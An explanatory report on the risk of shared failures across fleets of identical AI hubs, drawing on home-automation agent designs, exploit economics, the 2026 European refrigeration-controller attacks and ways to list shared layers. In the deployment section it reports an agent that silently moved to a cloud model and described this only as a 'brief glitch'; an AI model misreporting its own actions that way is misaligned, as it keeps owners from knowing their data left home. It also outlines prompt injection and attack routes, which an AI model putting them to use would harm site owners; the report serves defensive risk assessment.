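# One exploit, thousands of AI hubs: judging and reducing the risk of identical deployments

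## AI hubs, exploits and software monoculture

An AI hub is a device or program that runs an AI agent and can send commands to other equipment on a site, such as door locks, heaters, cameras or production machines. The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. A fleet is all the hubs of one make, or all those that one operator runs. The hubs in a fleet mostly run the same software, so a flaw in one is usually present in the rest, and an attack that opens a lock in one house may work in thousands of others.

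A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. It protects only the hubs that have installed it, and the maker stops issuing patches when support ends. The back end consists of the maker's servers, which register, control and update the hubs. A hub is reachable if an attacker's messages can get to it directly, through a cloud service or through content that the agent reads. A software monoculture is a population of machines that mostly run the same software and so share its flaws.

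Monocultures produce shared failures, in which many units fail together from one cause. The average number of failures doesn't distinguish these from independent failures. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hubs. If each hub fails independently with a yearly chance of one in a thousand, the insurer will get roughly ten claims every year. If instead all 10,000 fail together in one year out of a thousand, the average is still ten a year, but the insurer will get no claims for a very long time and then 10,000 at once.

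### From a request to a lock

Amazon gives "Alexa, lock the door" as an everyday request to Alexa+, its assistant built on language models. Alexa+ then contacts the household's paired smart lock. The steps between the request and the lock are easier to follow in Home Assistant, a home-automation program with public code and documentation. Its developer guide describes how a request to a language model becomes a command to a device.

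When the resident speaks or types the request, Home Assistant assembles a list of tools for it. The list can vary with the device or assistant the request came from. Home Assistant sends the model the request, the list and instructions for using the tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details to fill in, such as "lock" and "front door". Home Assistant checks that these details have the right form, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which can call another tool or write an answer for the resident. The sample code in the guide allows ten such rounds.

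The standard set of tools covers only the devices that the owner has chosen to expose, and it excludes administrative tasks. A wider set "reaches everything", according to Home Assistant, but only administrators can use it, and voice devices around the house cannot. Each tool also has labels that inform the model's choice by showing whether the tool can change or delete something. A tool without labels counts as the least safe kind. The check on a command's details covers only their form, so a well-formed command to unlock the door passes whether the idea came from the resident or from an attacker.

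Once the model has produced a command, the device responds quickly. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) timed 150 commands to a light in a home installation that they use daily. On average, 117 milliseconds passed between the agent's command and confirmation that the light had changed. Carrying the message took about a third of that time, and Home Assistant spent the rest reading the light's state, switching it and checking the result. The researchers estimate that a door lock needs about 500 milliseconds to move, so monitoring software could catch a bad command before the bolt moves, but a person watching a screen could not.

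### From a request to a machine

In a factory, the command passes through an extra layer, the programmable logic controller, a dedicated real-time computer that already runs the machine. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes operators who speak or type requests instead of working through nested menus on a touch panel. If an operator asks for a slower conveyor, the language model interprets the request, and the agent built around it turns the interpretation into an action. The agent sends that action to the controller over OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment. The controller hosts a server with readable and writable values. The agent's software writes a new speed there, and the controller applies it.

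In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024), Xia, Jazdi and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart built a framework that lets a language model control an automation system from end to end. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes this work and describes a model that interprets events in the plant, plans production and controls the operations. The group calls this a proof of concept. Factories are thus at a much earlier stage than homes, where the same basic design is already a mass-market product.

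### Where the agent runs

The agent can run on the device, in the maker's cloud, or split between the two, and where it runs determines where a shared flaw would be.

Alexa+ is mainly a cloud system. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the latest Echo speakers process speech, sound and images on their own chips, while Amazon's servers host the back-end logic, the stored data, the language models and the service that issues digital certificates to smart-home devices. Other systems can run AI locally. An owner of Home Assistant can run a small model on a computer in the house, and SwitchBot, a maker of home devices, advertises local AI in its AI Hub. In a mixed arrangement, the hub stays at home but the model runs on an outside company's servers. Home Assistant's *OpenAI* and *Anthropic* guides both describe such a model controlling exposed devices through Home Assistant's tools. Its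 *llama.cpp* guide covers self-hosted models on a local or remote server. The same hub software can therefore be used in any of the three arrangements, and the product name on an inventory is not enough to tell which.

Zhan and colleagues treat cloud, local and mixed deployments as different security problems. A cloud agent is a single point of compromise, but it also gives the maker one place to enforce rules and keep records. An attacker has to break into each local agent separately, but nobody has a central view of them. A mixed deployment has the weaknesses of both unless its designers divide the work carefully.

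Having to break into each local agent is much less of an obstacle when the hubs are identical. The installation in the study was far from uniform, with three kinds of computer running three companies' models. It was also only partly local, because most of the agents' calls to their models went to cloud providers, although messages to the lights and switches stayed in the house.

Hubs bought as "local" may also start using a cloud model without anyone noticing. When Zhan and colleagues gave one agent more sensor data than its local model could handle, the software switched to a cloud model. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and nothing in its report or the message log showed that household data had left the building.

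Zhan and colleagues cite a February 2026 breach of DJI's Romo robot vacuum cleaners, in which compromised credentials gave control over some 7,000 machines. These were cloud-managed robots rather than AI hubs, but this kind of attack matters for hubs too, because an attacker who can give orders through the maker's servers does not need to break into each device separately.

### How many are in use

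Amazon publishes the most figures. It counts over 600 million Alexa devices (Amazon, 2025, updated July 2026), but far fewer people use Alexa+. Amazon (2026) reports that tens of millions joined the early-access programme before it opened the assistant to all customers in the United States. By July it was also open to everyone in Canada and in early access in eight other countries. Amazon has connected it to tens of thousands of services and devices.

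The gap between those two numbers could close quickly, because households do not need new hardware. Amazon announced in January 2026 that 97% of the devices it had shipped could run Alexa+, according to *Amazon: 97% of our devices are ready for Alexa+* (Gülen, 2026), a report from the CES trade show.

Google is making the same change with Gemini for Home, the successor to Google Assistant. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that Gemini for Home will replace Assistant on every speaker, display, camera and doorbell Google made in the past decade, and that a spring update extended it to 16 countries. The switch is permanent and covers the whole household. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, compatible devices "always use Gemini" after the switch, including any added later.

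Google says its home programming interfaces can reach hundreds of millions of devices. It also invites service providers and hardware makers to build on Gemini for Home, so products sold under different brand names may depend on the same platform.

The makers supplied all of these numbers, which count devices or customers. They do not show how many homes have an assistant that can open a lock or turn up a heater, which someone assessing physical risk would want to know. Many Alexa devices probably do little more than play music and set timers. The 600 million figure is best read as an upper limit on Amazon's fleet.

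### Why makers and buyers choose uniformity

The idea of monoculture comes from biology. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) describes the American corn harvest of 1970, when more than 70% of farmers grew the same high-yield variety. That variety was vulnerable to a blight, which destroyed more than 15% of the corn in North America. Although most of the crop was exposed, most of it survived. A fleet of identical hubs could likewise suffer a loss well short of total.

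Like the farmers who planted that corn, software buyers have good reasons to standardise. Rosenzweig attributes this to cost. An organisation with a single operating system pays less to buy and maintain it, trains its staff once, connects its systems more easily and upgrades with less trouble. Procurement offices also tend to stay with their existing supplier out of habit. He cites a market study in which Microsoft held 85% of the US government's market for office software. Rosenzweig, whose consulting firm has had clients with an interest in the subject, considers the risk manageable for most organisations but unacceptable for national defence.

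The same reasoning applies to hubs. A shop chain with one make of hub in every branch needs one set of instructions, one support contract and one stock of spares. The maker writes and tests one main version, and a single update improves every unit. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more* that in November 2026 Google finished rolling out faster responses to common smart-home commands across Gemini for Home. The maker can distribute security patches the same way, which is an advantage of uniformity, and specialists still dispute whether a mixture of platforms would be safer.

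### What an exploit costs

Identical hubs increase risk mainly because attackers can reuse an exploit. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit takes skill, time and money, but the attacker only has to do it once. Using the exploit again on an identical, reachable hub takes few extra resources, so each additional hub makes the original work more worthwhile. Slow patching keeps targets available for longer, and weak oversight delays the maker or operator in discovering the attack and responding.

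*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) expresses this as a simple formula, which its authors call a toy model:

value = (profit per exploit × number of machines affected) − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

An attacker breaks even when the profit from each machine equals the fixed cost divided by the number of machines. If the fixed cost were $200,000 (an invented figure), the attacker would need to make $20 from each of 10,000 hubs, but only two cents from each of 10 million. The larger product may well have better defences, but if they raise the cost of an exploit tenfold, to $2 million, the attacker still needs only 20 cents per hub. The paper argues more generally that an exploit for an application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for an application with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper.

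The profit term is the least certain part of the formula when the target is a hub. According to the paper, criminals who attack ordinary computers have a ready supply of tools for ransom attacks. A burglar gains nothing from an unlocked door in another country, so many hubs may be worth little to a thief, however many one exploit can open. Hubs that control heating, refrigeration or production lines could be more profitable, because an owner might pay to get control back. An attacker who wants disruption may not care about profit, so the formula is only a rough guide in that case.

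The fixed cost has several parts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), an analysis of the economics of finding software flaws, separates the cost of generating possible findings from the costs of confirming them, proving that they do harm, preparing a fix and getting the fix shipped. The cost per confirmed finding is the total spent on generating and checking candidates, divided by the number that survive the check. If a search costs $50,000 and produces 1,000 candidates, of which 2% prove real, each real one costs $2,500. AI tools, for example, may make searching cheaper, but the checking limits how far this figure can fall. An attacker can stop once the exploit works, while the maker also has to pay for the fix and get it onto every hub.

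Attackers can compare the old software with the patched version to work out what the maker repaired. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) warns that they can often do this and begin attacking the old version long before every system has the update. A patch therefore makes an exploit easier to develop while reducing the number of targets, and hubs that are slow to install it may be in more danger after its release than before.

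*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a small-exploit principle: if three or four software stacks run on 90% of machines, one exploit for each stack puts that 90% at risk. The paper also offers a proof that the vulnerabilities across all software are infinite in number, but the principle depends only on market share. The 90% figure holds only if every machine is reachable and the exploit works on each one. Hubs with the same software can still differ in their settings, in the devices their owners have exposed and in what their agents read. Language models add some variation too, since the same input does not always produce the same action.

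### What kinds of evidence exist

No mass physical attack through AI hubs is publicly known. The evidence on how agents behave when they control real equipment comes from small installations and prototypes. Zhan and colleagues measured a single testbed with one home-automation platform. They tested no defences and excluded prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads and the agent follows them. There appear to be no published loss records for AI hubs from which an insurer could calculate a rate.

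Estimates of the risk must therefore rely on evidence from related systems. Software agents on computers show how attackers can manipulate a model that has tools, though these agents usually don't control physical devices such as locks or heaters. Cloud-managed robots such as the Romo show what an intruder can do with control of a back end. The closest evidence on physical equipment comes from ordinary connected controllers with no AI agent, such as those attackers reached in supermarket refrigeration systems in 2026.

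## The attacks on supermarket refrigeration controllers in 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration systems at about 700 shops and food businesses in France and raised the temperature. A second wave hit shops in other European countries three weeks later. The equipment was ordinary connected controllers, not AI hubs, and investigators have reported no evidence that the attackers used AI. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, a Reuters report, mentions the rise of AI-powered attacks only as background. But the controllers resemble hubs in the ways that matter for shared failure. Makers sell them in large numbers with the same software, each one controls other equipment on its site, and many were reachable from anywhere on the internet.

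### What a supervisory controller does

Commercial refrigeration usually has two layers of control. A field controller on each fridge or freezer reads the temperature sensors and runs the compressor, the fans and the heater that melts frost. A supervisory controller can manage many field controllers over a cable. Technicians log in to its web page to read temperatures, review alarms and change settings. Claroty, an industrial security company, describes this arrangement in its research on the XWEB Pro, a supervisory controller made by the American company Copeland. An attacker who takes over the supervisory controller can send commands to every fridge connected to it, much as someone who takes over an AI hub can control the locks and heaters in a house.

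Supermarkets have reasons to connect this equipment to the internet. European rules require them to keep timestamped temperature records and have an alarm for abnormal rises, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. Remote access also lets an engineer deal with a fault without driving to the shop.

The same controller can therefore handle both the cooling and the warning. Claroty's researchers demonstrated the danger on a small refrigerator they had built and connected to an XWEB Pro. They broke into the controller over the network and switched off the cooling fans. The contents gradually warmed while the display kept showing a normal temperature. In another test, they made the display show any value they chose between −50°C and 110°C.

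### The flaws and fixes that came first

Much of the equipment in the French attack came from Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Its AK-SM 800A supervisory controller had three known vulnerabilities, and Danfoss had issued patches for all of them more than a year before the attack.

The most important flaw was a hidden maintenance login with a password that outsiders could work out. Danfoss (2025) fixed this in version 4.2 of its software, published in March 2025. Its advisory described the consequence as a leak of information, such as usernames and store names. CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series*, an advisory that the American government's cybersecurity agency issued that May, described a much more serious consequence, that an attacker might run their own code on the controller. An owner who read only Danfoss's advisory could reasonably have put off the update. CISA knew of no attacks at the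 time and considered the flaw difficult to exploit. It also advised owners to keep control equipment off the internet.

Danfoss' *Post-Authentication Vulnerabilities* (1 August 2025) covers the other two vulnerabilities. Both required an attacker to be logged in already. One let the attacker run commands on the controller, and the other could crash its web page. Version 4.3.1 removed both. The login flaw and the command flaw were more dangerous together, because the first gave an outsider the access that the second required.

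Claroty had found all three and reported them privately. In August 2026, a year after the last patch, it published *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*, which left out some of the details needed to repeat the attack. The French attack followed two months later. This timing does not show that the publication helped the attackers, because they could have been comparing the old and patched software since the previous summer.

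None of these patches helped owners of the older AK-SM 800 and AK-SC 355, which Danfoss no longer supported. After the attack, the company reported that most of the affected controllers were either these models or newer ones running outdated software.

Claroty found 23 vulnerabilities in Copeland's XWEB Pro, and Copeland fixed them in version 1.13. CISA published an advisory in February 2026 and again recommended keeping the controllers off the internet. So owners of both makes had patches for the supported models and clear advice about internet exposure months before anyone attacked the French shops.

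### The night of 11 October

The manager of an Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, believes the attack on his store began at about 11 pm. No alarm alerted anyone, and the attack went unnoticed for about five hours, until a delivery driver happened to find the stock room flooded at 4 am. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that the cold room had reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers.

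At many stores the attackers forced the defrost heaters to run continuously. They also changed target temperatures, and at one supermarket near Bordeaux they reportedly moved the freezer setting from −22°C to 150°C. A technician there saw several settings change every second, which suggests that a program was entering them. The equipment itself stayed well below 150°C. Intermarché reported 50°C for about six hours, and Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reports 80°C at one store. Some units caught fire, and the French government's report counted at least 15 fires.

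The usual figure for the attack's size is about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, or 7%, as in Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). But the 700 commercial sites in the government's report include small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories as well as supermarkets, so the true share of supermarkets is somewhat below 7%.

The retailers' own counts were lower and changed over time. An Intermarché spokesperson confirmed 150 affected stores, Carrefour confirmed 80 of its 6,000 (1.3%), and Groupe Casino said 5% of its Monoprix supermarkets were affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Monoprix has about 490 stores, so 5% is roughly 25. Cybernews' *Hackers turn up supermarket fridges to 50°C, threatening millions in food losses* reports that the broadcaster BFMTV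 counted around 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, which belong to the same group, and nearly 100 Coopérative U stores. The highest of these counts add up to about 500, which leaves some 200 sites among other chains and independent businesses. No large chain reported that most of its stores were affected.

Estimates of the financial loss also rose quickly. Intermarché's spokesperson first spoke of "at least thousands of euros", but the chain's chief executive later expected tens of millions nationwide. Two supermarkets in Haguenau, in Alsace, lost €270,000 of stock between them. At the same average loss per site, all 700 sites would have lost about €95 million of stock. This is probably too high because small butchers have less to lose, but it leaves out fire and water damage, lost trade and repairs. Technicians had to inspect and restore the systems site by site. A repair company that can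 handle a few broken freezers a week may have a long queue when hundreds of shops call on the same morning. An insurer that multiplies the cost of an ordinary breakdown by 700 will therefore probably underestimate the loss.

Many owners reacted by disconnecting their controllers. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected equipment, counted 1,825 Danfoss control panels in France on 11 October and 537 on 14 October, a fall of 71%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*. In other countries the number fell only from 1,166 to 966. Patched panels in France, those running version 4.3.1 or later, disappeared at about the same rate as unpatched ones. If the French owners had been installing patches, the patched share of the panels still online would have grown.

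Disconnecting the field controllers from the internet was a sensible emergency measure because they can keep cooling without a connection. The owner of an AI hub may not have this option, since a hub that relies on a cloud model stops working as an agent when disconnected.

Mynavi News' *フランスのスーパー350店超にサイバー攻撃、冷蔵庫内が50度に上昇* (2026) reports that CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, warned against merely resetting the controllers. A reset would restore the settings for a while, but attackers could get in again the same way unless the owner also updated the software and took the login page off the open internet.

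On 9 November France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The evidence included the computers the attackers worked from, similarities with the unit's earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi. Iran routinely denies such operations, and Reuters could not establish exactly how the French had reached their conclusion. If the French are right, the attackers wanted disruption rather than money.

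### The wave of 1–2 November

The second wave came on the night of 1–2 November. *European Refrigerator Controller Redux* (Austin, 2026), an article for Censys, reports that it affected stores in at least seven major chains, along with butchers and small grocers, in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Later reports added Finland. Reuters put the total at more than 100 establishments across Europe, far fewer than in France alone in October. Carrefour Belgium confirmed that 15 stores were affected, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets*.

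The French blood service was hit the same night. Temperatures rose in cold rooms at three of its blood banks after someone compromised one of its refrigeration suppliers. Staff moved some of the blood to other cold storage, and the Los Angeles Times reported no damage to blood products. The intruder went through the supplier rather than attacking a controller with an open login page.

The best technical record of that night comes from a commercial refrigeration site that Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about cyberattacks, did not name. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) summarises the group's analysis. In the early hours of 2 November, attackers used two administrator sessions to read the settings of 31 devices through an XWEB Pro and then make 743 changes. They set target temperatures of 110°C and 150°C,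 muted alarms and locked the keypads that staff would have used to correct the settings. The log does not record the temperatures the equipment reached or whether any food spoiled.

It is unclear whether the same people carried out both waves. Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed the supermarket attacks on 4 November, but investigators had not confirmed this. Ransom-ISAC found no evidence linking its case to either group or to the October attack. The changes looked similar, but anyone with administrator access could have made them. Ronald and Bairin (2026), in *France blames Iran for ‘unprecedented’ supermarket fridge cyberattack*, also call the connection between the waves unclear. An insurer whose policy pays per event should be cautious about treating the waves as a single event.

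### Why the counts of exposed controllers differ

News reports on the attacks contain several counts of refrigeration controllers open to the internet, from fewer than 3,000 to almost 13,000. The counts cover different equipment.

| Count | Equipment | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| 2,765 | Danfoss AK-SM 800A | Censys data, published by Claroty in August 2026 |
| 3,726 | Danfoss AK-SM 800A | Shodan, 19 August 2026, reported by Infosecurity Magazine |
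| 2,991 | Danfoss control panels, including older models | Censys, 11 October 2026, reported by Infosecurity Magazine |
| 12,976 | Refrigeration services in 99 countries | Forescout, October 2026, reported by Ahmed |

The largest number comes from Forescout, another security company, and is reported in *12,976 Refrigeration Controls Found Exposed Online in 99 Countries* (Ahmed, 2026). It covers refrigeration services generally, whereas the other three cover Danfoss equipment. One device can offer several services, so the number of controllers may be lower. Dividing 700 damaged sites by 12,976 would therefore not give a meaningful attack rate.

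The first two rows concern the same model but differ by almost a thousand. Censys and Shodan use different scanning methods and different rules for recognising a product, and they scanned on different dates. Neither counts every controller Danfoss sold, most of which may be behind a firewall. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* adds that 2,765 is the number of login pages a stranger could reach, not the number running vulnerable software.

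Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* warns that the published counts of controllers are inflated, in part by honeypots, which are decoys that researchers put online to observe attackers. The researcher Max Günther set up honeypots that posed as the freezers of an imaginary pizza chain. According to Johnson (2026), in *Researchers continue to find serious vulnerabilities in internet connected refrigerators*, attackers began probing them within a day, and someone apparently logged in and defrosted the virtual pizzas. This is good evidence that exposed controllers attract attention quickly, although publicity about the attacks had probably led more people to look for them.

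Censys saw 1,825 Danfoss panels in France on 11 October, the count closest to the French attack. The 700 damaged sites equal 38% of that number. Even this comparison is rough, because some of the damaged sites used other makes, a shop may have more than one panel, and some panels may have been decoys. A maker or operator of AI hubs should be able to make a more accurate estimate by counting the units registered with its back end and checking which accept connections from outside.

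### How far this was one exploit

A single exploit could have caused all the damage only if every affected site had the same vulnerability and the attackers used it each time. Early reports were consistent with this. Most of the affected controllers appeared to be from Danfoss, many ran old software, and Claroty had just shown how an outsider could use two known flaws to gain control. An official in the prime minister's office said that ANSSI had identified a flaw in Danfoss software.

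Later reports described problems at shops without Danfoss equipment. An E. Leclerc supermarket in the Tarn, in south-west France, had refrigeration trouble and used controllers from Dixell, an Italian brand that Copeland owns. CERT-FR's alert of 12 October named four affected product families: Danfoss AK-SC and AK-SM, Dixell XWEB and Copeland XWEB. The two XWEB families have a common origin, so the four families represent two makers' technology. An exploit for a flaw in Danfoss software probably wouldn't work on an XWEB controller, so the attackers must have had at least two exploits, or a way in that didn't depend on a software flaw.

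Ransom-ISAC found that the intruders at the site with 743 changes had logged in with the factory password, which the owner had never replaced. Updating that controller's software would not have kept them out unless the update also forced a new password. This was only one site in the November wave, so the finding does not establish how the attackers entered the French shops in October.

Other people were breaking into XWEB controllers in different ways at about the same time. SecurityScorecard, a security-rating company, investigated nine internet addresses that had begun sending spam and confirmed that three belonged to XWEB controllers. It suspected a botnet, a set of hijacked devices controlled together, and thought its operators had probably used a login flaw that Copeland had already fixed. The company had low to medium confidence in its overall findings and did not connect them with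 the attacks on food.

On 13 November another security company, VulnCheck, published 14 more vulnerabilities, this time in the XWEB EVO, which Johnson said was among the systems affected in France. Each flaw let an attacker take full control of the controller, and attackers were already using at least two of them. Copeland had patched the supported versions, but older ones remained exposed. These findings don't identify the October exploit, but they make it less likely that there was only one. Fixing one known vulnerability would also have left attackers with other ways into the same equipment.

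The spam case shows how an attacker could earn money from a hub in another country. A freezer's controller is useful to a spammer because it is a small, unmonitored computer with a steady internet connection. A hub connected to nothing more dangerous than a lamp is just as useful for sending spam.

The choice of targets is also a hint, because a flaw in supermarket refrigeration software would not explain an intrusion at a power plant. The October campaign's targets included several small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were "moderate", according to ANSSI's statement in MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

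The exact method was still not public in early November. CERT-FR advised owners to check passwords as well as software versions and to stop exposing login pages to the internet. Danfoss emphasised old software, while Intermarché's spokesperson mentioned both outdated software and inadequately protected remote connections. These explanations are compatible, because an unpatched flaw in a login page is much easier to exploit when anyone can open the page. Claroty's chief technology officer, Amir Preminger, did not consider the attack sophisticated, but he thought that somebody must have planned its effect, because mistyping a number would not start a defrost cycle.

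The common factor may therefore have been how the controllers were managed as much as the software they ran. Shops, or the companies that maintained their refrigeration, put the login pages of old controllers on the open internet and often did not update them. SecurityWeek's *Refrigeration Systems Used by Supermarkets, Hospitals Left Exposed Online* had earlier described thousands of exposed systems from a third manufacturer, the Scottish company Resource Data Management, whose users had not changed the default passwords. Ransom-ISAC also found that outside companies that manage controllers remotely often fail to install updates.

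Someone judging this risk from a list of products would have put Danfoss and Copeland shops in separate groups and expected them to fail separately. But if one maintenance company had set up both in the same careless way, they could have failed on the same night. The same could happen to two makes of AI hub if one installer gives both the same password. The shops in France had more in common than their software, but uniform software still mattered because automated commands that worked on one Danfoss controller could work on many others.

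### The stores outside ICA's central network

The November wave affected 23 stores of ICA, a Swedish grocery chain. The refrigeration equipment in those stores was outside the chain's centrally managed network, which suggests that central management protected the rest. This is plausible because a central team can keep login pages off the internet, replace factory passwords and install patches without relying on each shopkeeper to do so.

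The attacks don't prove that central management protected the stores inside ICA's network, because that also depends on how many stores in each group had the vulnerable model. Suppose that 200 stores had it, 40 outside the central network and 160 inside (invented figures). If attackers hit 23 of the 40 and none of the 160, central management probably protected the 160. But if only two stores inside the network had that model, the fact that neither was hit would be very weak evidence. The managed stores may have used newer equipment or another make, or the attackers may never have tried them. ICA could settle much of this by publishing how many stores in each group had the affected controllers and whether its logs contain failed attempts to get into the managed ones.

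Central management also has the drawback that the Romo breach exposed, because an intruder in the chain's network might be able to reach every store connected to it.

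## Listing what the hubs in a fleet share

An assessment starts with a list of everything the hubs have in common. Listing every layer, from the chip inside the hub to the person who installs it, is safer than listing only products, because a flaw in any layer can affect every hub that shares it. A product list can miss that different makes have the same careless installer, as may have happened in the refrigeration attacks.

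### The shared layers

The table covers seven layers. The language model and its add-ons are an eighth, which needs tests of its own.

| Layer | What one flaw could reach | Who can fix it | How to find out that it is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and its development kit | Every hub with that chip, plus other makers' products | The chip maker writes the fix and the hub maker builds it into an update | Open one unit of each hardware version, read the chip markings and ask for the kit's version number |
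| Firmware and libraries | Every hub on an affected version | The hub maker, sometimes only after a library's authors have acted | Get a list of software components for each version, and count the hubs on each version |
| Default passwords and settings | Every hub whose owner kept them | The owner or installer, or the maker through an update that forces a change | Set up two new units and compare them |
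| Keys and device tokens | Every hub with the same key, or everything that one token unlocks | The maker, by issuing new keys and cancelling the old ones | Ask how the factory creates keys, and have a tester compare two units |
| Back end | Every hub registered with it, often across several product lines | The maker or its cloud supplier, usually without the owners' help | Ask which products use the same servers, and have a tester check whether one account can control another's hub |
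| Update service | Every hub that installs its updates | The maker or its supplier | Ask who can approve an update and which products it would go to |
| Installer or maintenance contractor | Every site the contractor set up or can log in to, whatever the brand | The contractor, with the owners | Ask owners who has remote access, and ask the contractor how it sets passwords |

Firmware is the software built into a device. Hub makers build it on a development kit, a package of basic software that the chip maker supplies to make the chip work, often including a version of Linux. They usually keep the software versions that came with the kit. If someone finds a flaw in the kit, the fix has to go from the chip maker to the hub maker and then to the hub, and it may never arrive if either company no longer supports the product.

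The back end uses keys and tokens to identify which hub or account is calling. If every unit contains the same key, someone who extracts it from one unit can use it against the rest. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) describes a case of this in cloud-managed robots. Yarbo's phone app contained the same login details for all users and devices, and anyone who extracted them could read data from the whole fleet and send commands to any robot. Removing the details from the app would not have solved the problem, because Yarbo's servers did not check which robots an account was allowed to control. Any stolen login could still have given access to the entire fleet. So the assessor has to ask whether each hub has its own key and whether that key works only for that hub.

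The update service should have its own row even if the maker runs it on the same servers as its other services. It can replace the software on every hub, so an intruder there could do more than send commands, and a faulty update could disable the whole fleet even without an attacker.

The contractor's row is usually the hardest to fill in because the maker's records don't cover it. An insurer may find this easier than the maker does, since it can ask each policyholder for the name of its maintenance contractor and check whether the same name recurs.

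Each row should give the number of hubs and the evidence for it. Where the maker can't or won't answer, the assessor should write "unknown" and assume all the hubs share the layer until someone shows otherwise.

### Hidden sharing between brands

Different brands can sell the same underlying product. Meari Technology supplies the hardware, software and cloud service for more than 300 camera brands, according to TechRepublic's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*. Forkast names Arenti, Luvion and Vimar among them and counts 1.1 million registered devices in 118 countries. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal found that anyone with an ordinary account could follow the messages of every camera on the platform, regardless of brand. These were ordinary connected cameras, but the same problem could arise with hubs. An insurer that covered ten hub brands built on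 one platform and treated them as ten separate risks would actually be carrying one large risk.

Brands can also share a single layer and differ in everything else. Roku, the baby-monitor maker Owlet and the camera seller Wyze all used Kalay, a tool for managing and communicating with devices. Researchers found four vulnerabilities in it. The Record's *Set of bugs puts software company and IoT device makers into motion* reports that more than 100 million devices could have been affected, a figure extrapolated from the number of companies using the tool. One layer further down, Kaiser, in *Advisory*, set out to examine one cable modem and found that severe flaws in the chip maker Realtek's development kit affected at least 65 companies.

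Old components can persist in new products this way. In 2026 the security company Finite State reported that a Wansview home camera had a type of flaw known for about 20 years. The camera uses AjCloud, a ready-made firmware platform that several other companies also build on. The researchers believe those companies' cameras could have similar flaws, but they have not shown that each one is vulnerable.

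Hidden sharing helps attackers find unpatched flaws. Eclypsium, another security company, warns that a published flaw in one maker's product can help people find the same flaw in other makers' products. The maker named in the report has probably prepared a patch by the time the flaw is published, but a maker that doesn't know it uses the same component has not, and its customers have had no warning.

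Public advisories therefore can't settle the question. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* describes researchers who kept finding vulnerabilities that affected several devices, only some of which had been reported. A brand missing from an advisory may be unaffected, or nobody may have checked it.

The best document to ask for is a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product's software and their versions. eSecurity Planet's *Wansview IoT Camera Flaw Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks* recommends these lists for finding outdated third-party components. An assessor can also compare lists from two brands to look for shared components. But the list normally covers the software on the device, so it won't show that two brands rent the same servers or that an installer uses one password everywhere. A buyer should also ask each maker who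 designed the circuit board, who wrote the firmware and who runs the servers, and the contract should require the maker to give notice if any of those companies change.

### How often one vulnerability crosses brands

The most detailed recent count comes from *Beyond Smart Homes* (Rezaei, Bayhan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Twente study of vulnerabilities in connected devices of all kinds, from cameras to infusion pumps. The study started with 15,116 entries from 2013 to 2024 in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and analysed the 14,696 that named both a maker and a product.

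The catalogue may spell a company's name in several ways, so that a flaw in one company's products appears to affect two. The researchers merged the variants with text-matching rules and then a language model, which reduced 2,097 apparent makers to 1,984. The model also sorted the products by type and by sector, such as consumer or industrial. Two reviewers checked samples of 200 and agreed that the product type was right in 84% and the sector in almost 89%. Mistakes in those labels don't affect the number of makers per flaw, but mistakes in merging company names could.

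| Makers affected by one vulnerability | Number of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Two | 457 |
| Three | 45 |
| Four | 32 |
| Five | 11 |
| Six to ten | 5 |

These add up to 550, just under 4% of the total. Flaws shared across one company's products were much more common. Of the flaws that affected a single maker, 15% (roughly 2,100) affected two or more of its products. Buying several models from one maker therefore gives less separation than it may appear to.

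The study counted each vulnerability once, however many devices had it, so its 96% figure doesn't measure how much of the risk stays within one brand. A flaw in two thermostats that sold 500 units each counts as much as a flaw in two brands with millions of customers. The four Kalay flaws would add only four to the total, although more than 100 million devices may have them. An insurer needs a count weighted by devices in use, but the CVE catalogue doesn't contain the sales figures needed to calculate it.

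The count also depends on which makers the catalogue names. If an entry names only the chip maker, or only a white-label supplier such as Meari, the flaw counts as affecting one company even if 50 brands sell affected products. Such entries would make the 4% too low. The data end in 2024, so they also miss most products that contain a language model.

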